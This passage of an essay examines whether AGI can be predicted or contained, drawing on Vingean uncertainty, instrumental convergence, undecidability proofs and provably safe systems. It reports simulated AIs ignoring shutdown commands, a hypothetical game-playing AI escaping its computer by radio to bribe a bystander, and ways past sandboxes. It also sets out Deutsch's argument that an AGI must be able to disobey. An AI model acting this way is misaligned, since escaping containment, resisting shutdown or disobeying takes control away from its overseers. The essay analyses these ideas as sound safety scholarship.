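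*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a related distinction between performing a task and predicting whether an AI system's output will be valid. Predicting validity can be much easier than performing the task, and it matters more to many users. Suppose two self-driving cars complete the same share of their trips safely, but one fails only in heavy rain and the other fails without any pattern. The owner of the first car can leave it at home when it rains, even if they can't predict how it will steer.

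Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can still be better than random. He expects the limit on prediction to matter most for superintelligence in novel domains. He also appeals to Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, two general results about programs, but the proof doesn't depend on either.

The same limit applies to predicting people. Patients can't foresee every decision a brain surgeon will make, because they would need to know as much brain surgery as the surgeon. They still have good reason to expect the surgeon to try to remove the tumour, and they can check the success rates that hospitals publish.

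### Unpredictable moves and a predictable result

A beginner playing a chess grandmaster is surer of losing than of the grandmaster's next move. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. Chess ratings can quantify it.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. The formula 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)), where the gap is the difference between two players' ratings, gives the weaker player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose a beginner is rated 1,200 and a grandmaster 2,800. The gap is 1,600, so the beginner's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^4), or about 0.0001. If we ignore draws, the beginner should win about one game in 10,000. The formula may well be inaccurate for such a large gap, since players this mismatched rarely meet, but the grandmaster is still the clear favorite.

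Suppose the grandmaster has 30 legal moves and the beginner thinks they are all equally likely. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and the uncertainty among *n* equally likely options is log₂ *n* bits. The beginner's uncertainty about the grandmaster's next move is therefore log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If the game must end in a win or a loss, and the beginner's chance of winning is *p*, the uncertainty about the result is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.0001, this is about 0.0015 bits. The beginner is more than 3,000 times as uncertain about the next move as about the result.

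The contrast is even greater over a whole game. If the grandmaster makes 40 moves and has 30 options each time, the beginner has about a 1 in 10^59 chance of guessing every move at random.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This is plausible for moves, at least up to a point. For results, the formula gives the opposite:

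| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | Uncertainty about the result (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1,600 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |

You can predict how a game will end without being able to predict the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

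When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you become more pessimistic because you suspect it has found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes you more hopeful because you assume it is a bad one picked by chance. Your belief about the result comes from knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to winning, not from adding up your beliefs about each move. People need this shortcut because they can't work out every possible sequence of moves, as a player with unlimited computing power could.

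The same reasoning applies outside chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a friend driving a passenger through a city. The passenger can expect to reach the right place without knowing the city or how well the friend knows it.

Anyone who builds a machine more capable than themselves has to think this way too. Deep Blue's programmers could not approve each move in advance, so they had to be satisfied that it would choose every move by looking for a way to win. According to Arbital, an AI designing its own successor would likewise have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

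### Knowing what the agent wants

The beginner's prediction assumes that the grandmaster wants to win. Suppose the beginner is his young daughter, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that he will lose on purpose to please her. Her uncertainty about the result rises from 0.0015 bits to about 0.47 bits, roughly 300 times as much, although he is as skilled as before and would be very good at losing if he chose to.

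A serious objection to relying on outcome prediction for AGI is that knowing a system will achieve its goal is reassuring only to someone who knows what the goal is. Chess has an unusually clear aim, but Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". A person who knows only that a superintelligence will certainly make the world better can predict very little about what will happen to their house.

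The reading notes *Direct specification* summarise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three ways to predict a superintelligence's motivation. People could predict it from design, if programmers give the system a goal and it keeps pursuing that goal. They could predict it from inheritance, if the system is copied from a human and keeps the human's motives. They could also predict some of what the system does from "convergent instrumental reasons", which are reasons for action that agents have under a wide range of final goals.

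Prediction from design is the most informative of these if it works. Bostrom had used a version of it in 1998, when he commented on Vinge's ideas at the invitation of the economist Hanson in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Bostrom argued that people should be able to influence the values of the first superintelligences, because people would create them or even become them. Those values would then determine what the world looked like. So forecasters could list the sets of values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, and predict that the world would settle into a state that maximised what one of those sets favours.

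Forecasters then have to predict human minds rather than superhuman ones, which is an improvement. But this assumes that the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Wiener warned that they might fail when he advised being quite sure of the purpose put into a machine. The assumption looks optimistic for today's language models, since developers do not write a goal into them.

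Inheritance would apply most directly to a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. That person's friends could predict much of the simulation's behavior, at least at first. They would be less able to predict its behavior after it had been copied ten thousand times and given control of an economy. Language models may also acquire some human motives by learning from human writing, but writing is a much less certain source of those motives than a copied brain.

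Predictions based on instrumental convergence require the least knowledge about the particular system. Instrumental convergence is the idea that whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will probably find it easier to get if it keeps running and has more resources. Arbital illustrates this with an alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If the machine contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they were there to carry electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Such predictions should get easier as agents become smarter, because a smarter agent is less likely to miss a useful step.

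Writers differ over how much this helps with prediction. Yampolskiy calls such instrumental goals universal and thinks that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) says only that they make a superintelligence "slightly more predictable". The more modest view seems right, because an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it, and one whose task takes five minutes on an ordinary laptop may have little use for extra resources. The idea still gives us a useful list of things to look out for, such as attempts to get more computing power than a task needs.

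Bostrom also offered Vinge a prediction on a larger scale. He expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if there were many competing superintelligences, people could predict some of their behaviour with ordinary economic reasoning. Both predictions concern what lies beyond Vinge's wall, but the first is little help in deciding what to do on Earth next year.

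### Winning by means nobody would recognise

Vinge's favourite comparison was of humans to goldfish. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. Hanson had argued in the 1998 exchange that the comparison fails because humans can think in general terms, and that any creature that can do so should be able to understand higher minds at least roughly, though perhaps slowly.

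Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. He restated his view as the milder claim that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past, and Hanson, in a follow-up post, *Singularity*, found it hard to object to that wording. Vinge's intuition still favoured the stronger claim. Even so, he said that if the change came slowly enough, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death", so he evidently did not think the difficulty of prediction made preparation pointless.

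In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of emails from the same debate, the programmer Hal Finney argued that even insects predict people in some ways that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans with nets, and cockroaches and fleas thrive around people. None of these insects understands people, but their instincts amount to a crude model of the world that accounts for people well enough for the insects to survive.

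The example is only partly encouraging. Natural selection took a very long time to produce those instincts, and the species that lacked them went extinct, so we don't count them. The dodo, for example, had no useful model of sailors. A butterfly's model covers hands and nets but not insecticide, which kills through chemistry that no butterfly could know about.

Yudkowsky calls this last problem strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in some domain if we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. An agent can surprise us in this way without being smarter than us, just by searching among options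 that people don't usually consider.

An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it can win by using facts we do not know, so that we would not recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. The standard example is air conditioning. Someone from the 10th century who was asked how to cool a house might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, as *strong uncontainability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, points out. Even if they drew the exact blueprint by chance, they would have no reason to expect the device to work until someone told them how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

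This weakens the earlier point about checking. People can check a multiplication because they know the rules of arithmetic, but they can't check a plan that relies on physics they have never heard of. They could still judge the plan by its results, just as a 10th-century visitor who sat in the air-conditioned room would soon notice that it was cool. But testing is a good answer only when people can undo a failed test.

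It also exposes a limit of Vingean uncertainty. Knowing that an agent is very capable gives a lower bound on what it can achieve, but no upper bound. This hardly matters in chess, where the beginner knows that the grandmaster will do at least well enough to win, and nothing is better than checkmate. But somebody defending a bank or a power grid wants to know the most that an attacker could do. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* notes that we may not be able to set a low upper bound on the success of a strongly uncontainable agent.

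There are two main arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. The first is that some domains are rich and only partly understood. Human psychology, for example, is very complicated, and people have often found surprising ways to manipulate each other, so there are probably more that nobody has found. This argument seems convincing, and it matters because nearly every AI system communicates with people.

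The second argument is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, even though they belonged to the same species as the people who lived in it. It would be strange if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. But air conditioning came from hundreds of years of experiments by many people, not from thinking harder than earlier generations. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments, but it would probably need some, and experiments take time and equipment that others may notice. Some things also stayed predictable over those centuries. A 10th-century general would have been baffled by a 20th-century army's weapons but would have known that the army needed food and water.

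### Known physics and simple games

Some human knowledge should hold for an agent of any intelligence. Another of Vinge's critics, the physicist Michael Nielsen, took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable and called it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. In his view, predictions might be much less reliable than before, but people could at least rule out some possibilities, starting with those that break the laws of physics. Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhuman minds could not reach.

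The LessWrong entry's example from chemistry is that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold by mixing non-radioactive chemicals. We can be confident of this because ordinary chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but leave the nuclei alone, and the nucleus determines whether an atom is lead or gold. The entry's other example, faster-than-light travel, is weaker. If such travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have reached us, and this is some evidence that nobody will ever discover it.

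Physics also limits how well a superintelligence could predict the world. AI Impacts, a research group, considers a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce magnifies any error in measuring the ball's position. Since nobody can measure the position more finely than the size of an atom, predicting the ball's motion for more than 12 bounces is impossible in principle. A superintelligence would face the same limit, though it might get around it by nudging the ball along the way if it had access to the table.

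Exclusions like these are reliable but leave a great deal open. Known physics rules out perpetual-motion machines, but it doesn't rule out most of the things people fear from AGI, such as fraud, cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

A smarter agent has less of an advantage in simple domains. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy can always get a draw, even against a perfect opponent. Vinge's Principle does not apply here because people can play perfectly too. A program that only plays noughts and crosses is also easy to inspect. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can verify such a program from its source code and that it is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". His pessimism is about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

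The limit holds only while the agent's options are confined to the game. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses player that uses the transistors in its computer as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The opponent knew everything about noughts and crosses, but the machine had options outside the game. Every computer sits in the real world, which is a rich domain, so a simple task makes an agent predictable only if something stops it from acting outside the task. The LessWrong entry leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence that an AI is contained would be closer to 20% or to 80%, given the best possible sandbox and no rich channel for communicating with people.

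## What the theory of computation proves about prediction and control

Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about computer programs. Because AI systems are programs, several writers argue from these proofs that nobody could predict or control AGI. The proofs apply whether or not a program is intelligent, and no amount of human cleverness will get around them. But they rule out only methods that must work on every possible program, and most people don't need a method that general.

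### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. It is easy to see that a program that prints "hello" will finish, and that one counting up from 1 until it reaches a negative number will not. A harder case is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody knows whether this program ever stops.

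The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm can give the right answer in a finite time in every case. A yes-or-no question about programs is called undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

To see why, suppose somebody has written a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the checker answers "stops", and stops if the checker answers "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker answers, so there can be no perfect checker.

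Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but a program that is still running after a year may stop later or run forever.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything a program might do. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program does when it runs, not on how the programmer wrote it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

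For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it squares the numbers it receives. Suppose one could, and you wanted to know whether some program M stops on an input w. You could write a new program that takes a number n, runs M on w, ignores the result, and returns n². This program squares numbers if M stops on w, and never returns anything if M runs forever. Checking whether it squares numbers would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), one of several recent papers that draw pessimistic conclusions about AI from such theorems, reproduces the general proof.

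Teachers still mark students' squaring programs. They read the code, and a three-line program leaves little room for doubt.

### A program that harms people if another program stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. They imagined a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running a program R on an input D would harm people, where D can be as complex as the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), lets the program run if and only if it would do no harm. Their argument that no such functions exist goes as follows:

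1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs M on w, isolated from the outside world.
3. If M stops, HaltHarm then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if M stops on w.
5. A perfect harm checker could thus tell whether M stops, for every M and w, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input and that at least one operation available to it harms people. Iyad Rahwan, a member of the team, concludes in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that the containment algorithm is "unusable".

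The five steps don't depend on superintelligence. If we replace HarmHumans() with an instruction to display the number 7, the same argument shows that nobody can write a perfect checker for whether a pocket calculator's programs will display 7, provided the calculator has unlimited memory and its programming language allows loops. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software has the same problem. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but people open apps anyway. They doubt that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. That seems right, but because of what a superintelligence might be able to do, not because of the theorem.

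*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes the basic objection that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

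Busy beavers illustrate this, although Alfonseca and colleagues use them for the opposite purpose. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that even the five-state case was open, with about 40 machines that nobody had proved to run forever. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, and larger cases get harder without limit, but people can still solve some of them.

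Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but think a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. CSER replies that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subprograms. This is harder to believe now than it was in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run new programs, so approving the original system is not enough.

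A better reply is that the proof itself assumes that any program can be contained. In its second step, M runs in isolation, and the proof takes for granted that M, which can be any program, cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it has access to HarmHumans(). If engineers could remove every harmful operation from a system's reach, they would not need to predict which programs it runs. Nobody knows how to do that for a machine that gives people advice, but this is a problem about people and computers rather than about undecidability.

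Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that we may not know when superintelligence has arrived. They state the theorem as covering any non-trivial property, but it covers only semantic ones, which concern what a program computes. Whether a program's text is longer than a page, for example, is a non-trivial property that anyone can check. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes the inference more thoroughly and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. This objection does not seem to affect the HaltHarm construction, because it uses the halting problem directly.

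### Rejecting what nobody can prove safe

Control(R, D) has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A cautious engineer can give up the second requirement. A checker that rejects everything is safe but useless, while one that approves only the programs it can prove safe may be both safe and useful. The Linux operating system checks some extensions to its core this way. Its built-in verifier rejects any it can't prove safe, including some that would have done no harm.

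Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but nonzero error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. If the checker is cautious, all of its errors can be rejections of harmless machines.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studied the drawbacks of this caution. In his model, a program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation. He proved that a sound checker, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, must fail to approve infinitely many safe ones. At least one of these is only slightly longer than the checker. It searches for the checker's approval of its own text and performs the forbidden operation if it finds that approval. A sound checker can't approve this program, because the program would then be unsafe. Without approval, the program never performs the operation, so it is safe,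 though little is lost by rejecting it.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also argues that the limit comes from a mismatch between what a formal system can describe and the information in an individual case, so more computing power would not remove it. This qualifies CSER's point, because it means that any given verifier will also be unable to verify some particular systems. But a developer who cannot get a proof for one design can try another.

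Pérez-Acle also ran experiments with programs in a toy language. Methods that never gave a wrong answer could determine whether a program was safe for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions. He then generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but watching 128 steps missed none at any length. He concluded that the obstacle to determining safety is "adversarial rather than typical".

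That is only partly reassuring, since a hostile AGI could deliberately write a program that misbehaves at step 129. A sound checker would still reject every unsafe program, but it might also reject a great deal of useful work. In another of Pérez-Acle's experiments, the simplest sound test accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Large language models are far more complicated than these machines, and a test that simple might accept almost nothing useful they could do.

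### Time limits and finite memory

The halting problem is undecidable partly because programs may run with no time limit. If a program is limited to an hour, anyone can find out whether it opens the safe in that time by running it for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the safe isn't real.

A cleverer checker could not always do this faster. Pérez-Acle adapts Contrary to show that a checker that is always right must spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs. Suppose a program runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished early, the program would have time to do the opposite before the limit, and the prediction would be wrong.

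Real computers also have limited memory, which makes the halting problem decidable for them in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2^*m* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Running it for that long would therefore show whether it ever stops.

A machine with just 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 38 characters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible states. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A computer that had examined a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. So even if the undecidability results don't apply to real computers, which are finite, it doesn't follow that anyone can check one.

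These numbers describe the worst case, and a single proof can often cover a vast number of states. If a program starts with an even number and only ever adds 2, we can prove that it will never reach an odd number without checking each even one. Whether people could find such proofs for an AGI depends on how it was built.

### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of finding out what it will do is substantially quicker than going through its steps. The motion of a planet in a simple orbit is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position in a thousand years without working through every day in between. To find the state of an irreducible process after a million steps, you have to compute a million steps or do an equivalent amount of work.

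Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Some quickly settle into a fixed pattern. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that any computer can, and it is irreducible.

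*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any AI expressive enough to be AGI would be irreducible and therefore unpredictable. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld give a good reason to doubt that irreducible systems must be unpredictable. They asked whether someone who didn't need every detail could predict an irreducible system, the way physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

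Israeli and Goldenfeld's method, coarse-graining, replaces each block of neighbouring cells with one new cell that keeps only some of the block's information. They then look for a rule that predicts the new cells without using the old ones. For rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, they divided the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. These blocks exactly follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Large black regions therefore shrink steadily from the edges, however disorderly the small details are.

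They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, but didn't know whether the other 16 were impossible to coarse-grain or just needed more computing power. Coarse-graining does not always make a rule easy to predict, and rule 146 may not be irreducible, since nobody had proved that it was. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they knew to be irreducible, and the easy prediction there was the trivial one that the pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears unless it was there at the start.

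This tells us very little about what rule 110 will do. But a guarantee that some configuration will never occur is what a safety engineer wants, if that configuration is the dangerous one. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for any pattern with a simple rule, whereas a safety engineer has to start with a particular danger and may find that no simple rule describes it.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* argues that almost every cellular automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. Wolfram expects "pockets" of reducibility inside irreducible systems, but he adds in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the irreducibility around them will always produce surprises.

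### Haider's five limits

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that five kinds of limit make complete control of AGI and superintelligence impossible. She defines complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. By the first half of this definition, nobody has complete control of a dog on a lead, because nobody can fully predict what it will do. The definition makes "people cannot control what they cannot predict" true by definition, but the important question is whether people could keep an unpredictable system safe.

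Two of Haider's limits come from logic. One is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that if a set of mathematical axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from it. Haider compares these statements to the command "Disobey this order", which no AI can obey without disobeying it. Soldiers can't obey that order either, but armies don't need them to. Operators need an AI to obey "stop", which contains no paradox.

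The other is unverifiability, which Haider bases on Löb's theorem. A consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. Haider imagines an AI that has to design a more powerful successor but acts only when it can prove that the consequences are good. The AI cannot prove that everything its successor proves will be true. This is a problem for AI systems that build other AI systems, but it doesn't rule out proofs of narrower facts, such as that the successor cannot alter a certain file.

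A third limit, incomputability, is the one Alfonseca and colleagues argue for. As an example of incorrigibility, Haider describes simulations in which an AI ignored shutdown commands because its reward function gave it too little incentive to obey them. These simulations show that designers can get the incentives wrong, but they don't show that this is unavoidable.

The remaining limit, indeterminacy, is that nobody can write down morality as a complete set of rules. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting pedestrians and crashing with its passengers inside, and moral theories disagree about what it should do. No theorem proves this limit, but it is probably the most serious of the five, because nobody can prove a machine safe without first defining "safe".

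Haider still recommends three forms of preparation: monitoring AI systems while they run, keeping people involved in the systems' decisions, and using formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification) where it helps.

### Systems built to be provable

Engineers can design a system so that its properties can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about whatever system they are given. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this is the only path to controllable AGI. They want powerful AI to run only on software and hardware that provably meet human specifications. People would struggle to write such long proofs, so AI would write them. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because a short, simple program can check a finished proof.

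*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The evidence may be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

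A more modest proposal is to make sure that AI systems always stop. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but point out that developers can still combine components they have proved aligned in ways that preserve alignment. Ordinary neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, already do a fixed amount of calculation for each output. If the input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle test all 2^*L* inputs.

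That is infeasible for any large input, so Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A "judge" function checks each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a harmless default instead. Everything the system returns then meets the judge's standard. But if other software runs the model in a loop, as in an AI agent, the combined system may never stop. A judge that checks one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a set number of steps.

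The published version has a more confident title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). "Resolve" is true only in the technical sense that an algorithm could determine whether a machine that is made to halt is aligned. Making the machine halt does not make it aligned, and the algorithm might take longer than the age of the universe.

Verification is more practical for the ordinary software around an AI than for the AI itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems, or that access controls govern every file a process reads or writes. It predicts that AI coding agents will make such proofs much easier to produce. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under stated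 assumptions, but that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

### Defining harm

Provable safety is hard partly because nobody has an agreed formal definition of harm or a complete model of the world, and more computing power would not solve this problem. An engineer can specify precisely that a program must not write outside a certain folder. "This email must not hurt anyone" is much harder to specify, because the same words may be a comfort to one reader and blackmail to another. Melo and colleagues likewise consider the judge function the main practical difficulty with their filter.

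The impossibility proofs also lack a formal definition of harm. In the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, "harm" is only the name given to a routine, and Pérez-Acle says that his forbidden operation is "not a model of harm". If harm has no formal definition, no theorem shows that machines can or cannot detect it.

A proof can also fail because its model omits something physical. Yudkowsky's noughts-and-crosses machine, which used its own transistors as a radio, would have passed any check that treated the computer as pure logic. Engineers could add radio signals to the model and put the machine in a shielded room, but they can only guard against routes they have thought of. Someone who can watch a system and stop it while it runs does not need a complete model in advance, but does need to notice the trouble in time.

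## New knowledge, creativity and the view that AGI must be disobedient

An AGI that did scientific research would make discoveries, and nobody can describe a discovery before making it. People would therefore fail to predict some of what the AGI did, even if it were no cleverer than they are. The philosopher Karl Popper made this argument about human history. Deutsch, who follows Popper on how people acquire knowledge, also argues that an AGI must be able to disobey.

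### Popper on predicting history

Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, attacks the view that the social sciences should predict history by finding the laws or trends behind it. He calls this view historicism. His preface, dated July 1957, gives a refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
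2. People cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how their scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So they cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. So the main aim of historicism is misconceived.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper says that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

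Popper thought this reasoning sound but did not count it as a proof. He published a proof elsewhere, which is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A predictor that tried would get the answer only after the event. He applied the same argument to societies of predictors.

Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery before it is made. A health minister in 1920 could not have described penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928. But the minister could reasonably have expected bacteriologists to find more treatments if they had more money, and could have set up a system for testing whatever they found. Popper accepts predictions of this general kind. Economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions. His argument rules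 out predicting historical events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them.

Even the content of a discovery is sometimes partly predictable. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict the properties of an unknown element, and four years later another chemist found gallium, which fitted the description well. Popper could reply that Mendeleev had already made the discovery and the later chemist confirmed it. That seems fair, but it means people can know a good deal about a future finding without knowing everything about it.

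The proof is also about predicting one's *own* results. A mathematics teacher can often predict which theorem a pupil is about to rediscover, because the teacher already knows it. People would not have this advantage over an AGI working on problems no person had solved, and the AGI could not foresee its own discoveries either.

Popper also objected to forecasting from a single case. Farnam Street quotes his remark that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. The comparison would fit the first AGI if its development involved a sudden change that no earlier AI system had gone through, but it fits less well if later systems differ from earlier ones mainly in degree.

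Popper's argument applies to any society that does science, with or without AGI. Governments already use patent offices to deal with inventions that nobody can describe in advance. The rules set what inventors must disclose and how long their protection lasts, whatever they invent. An AGI that made discoveries much faster than people do could still overwhelm such institutions, but because of its speed rather than because its discoveries were unpredictable.

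Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast transcript, shows how someone can accept Popper's view and still make predictions. Deutsch says he cannot predict humanity's future even one year ahead, but he is sure that if people survive for a million years in a society that keeps progressing, they will have spread through the galaxy but not through its whole cluster of galaxies. The second prediction is fairly safe, since light takes about 2.5 million years to reach us from the Andromeda galaxy.

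Deutsch's argument is weaker when he predicts AGI itself. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin's summary of a talk Deutsch gave, lists the claim that AGI is inevitable, though very hard and showing no sign of being imminent. Deutsch also thinks that building an AGI requires a theory nobody has yet. If future knowledge is unpredictable, "inevitable" can only mean that nothing in physics prevents AGI and that people will probably build it if they keep learning.

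### Deutsch's argument for disobedience

In "Beyond Reward and Punishment", Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for creating explanations. He holds that even imitation often requires this. Someone who watches another person make a fire has to guess why they are cutting a groove in a piece of wood, and then correct the guess if it is wrong. Following Popper, he thinks that people create all new knowledge in this way, by conjecture and criticism. His argument about AGI runs roughly as follows:

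1. An AGI is a program that can create explanations.
2. Creating explanations has no predetermined goal, because goals are ideas too, and a thinker invents and revises them along the way.
3. So an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that nobody can lay down a fixed test of which output is right for each input.
4. Every idea must be open to an AGI, so nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think, short of running it.
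5. So developers cannot make an AGI by training a program to meet an objective they have chosen, and an AGI must be able to disobey.

Deutsch calls ordinary programs TOMs, or Totally Obedient Morons, and says an AGI would be a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

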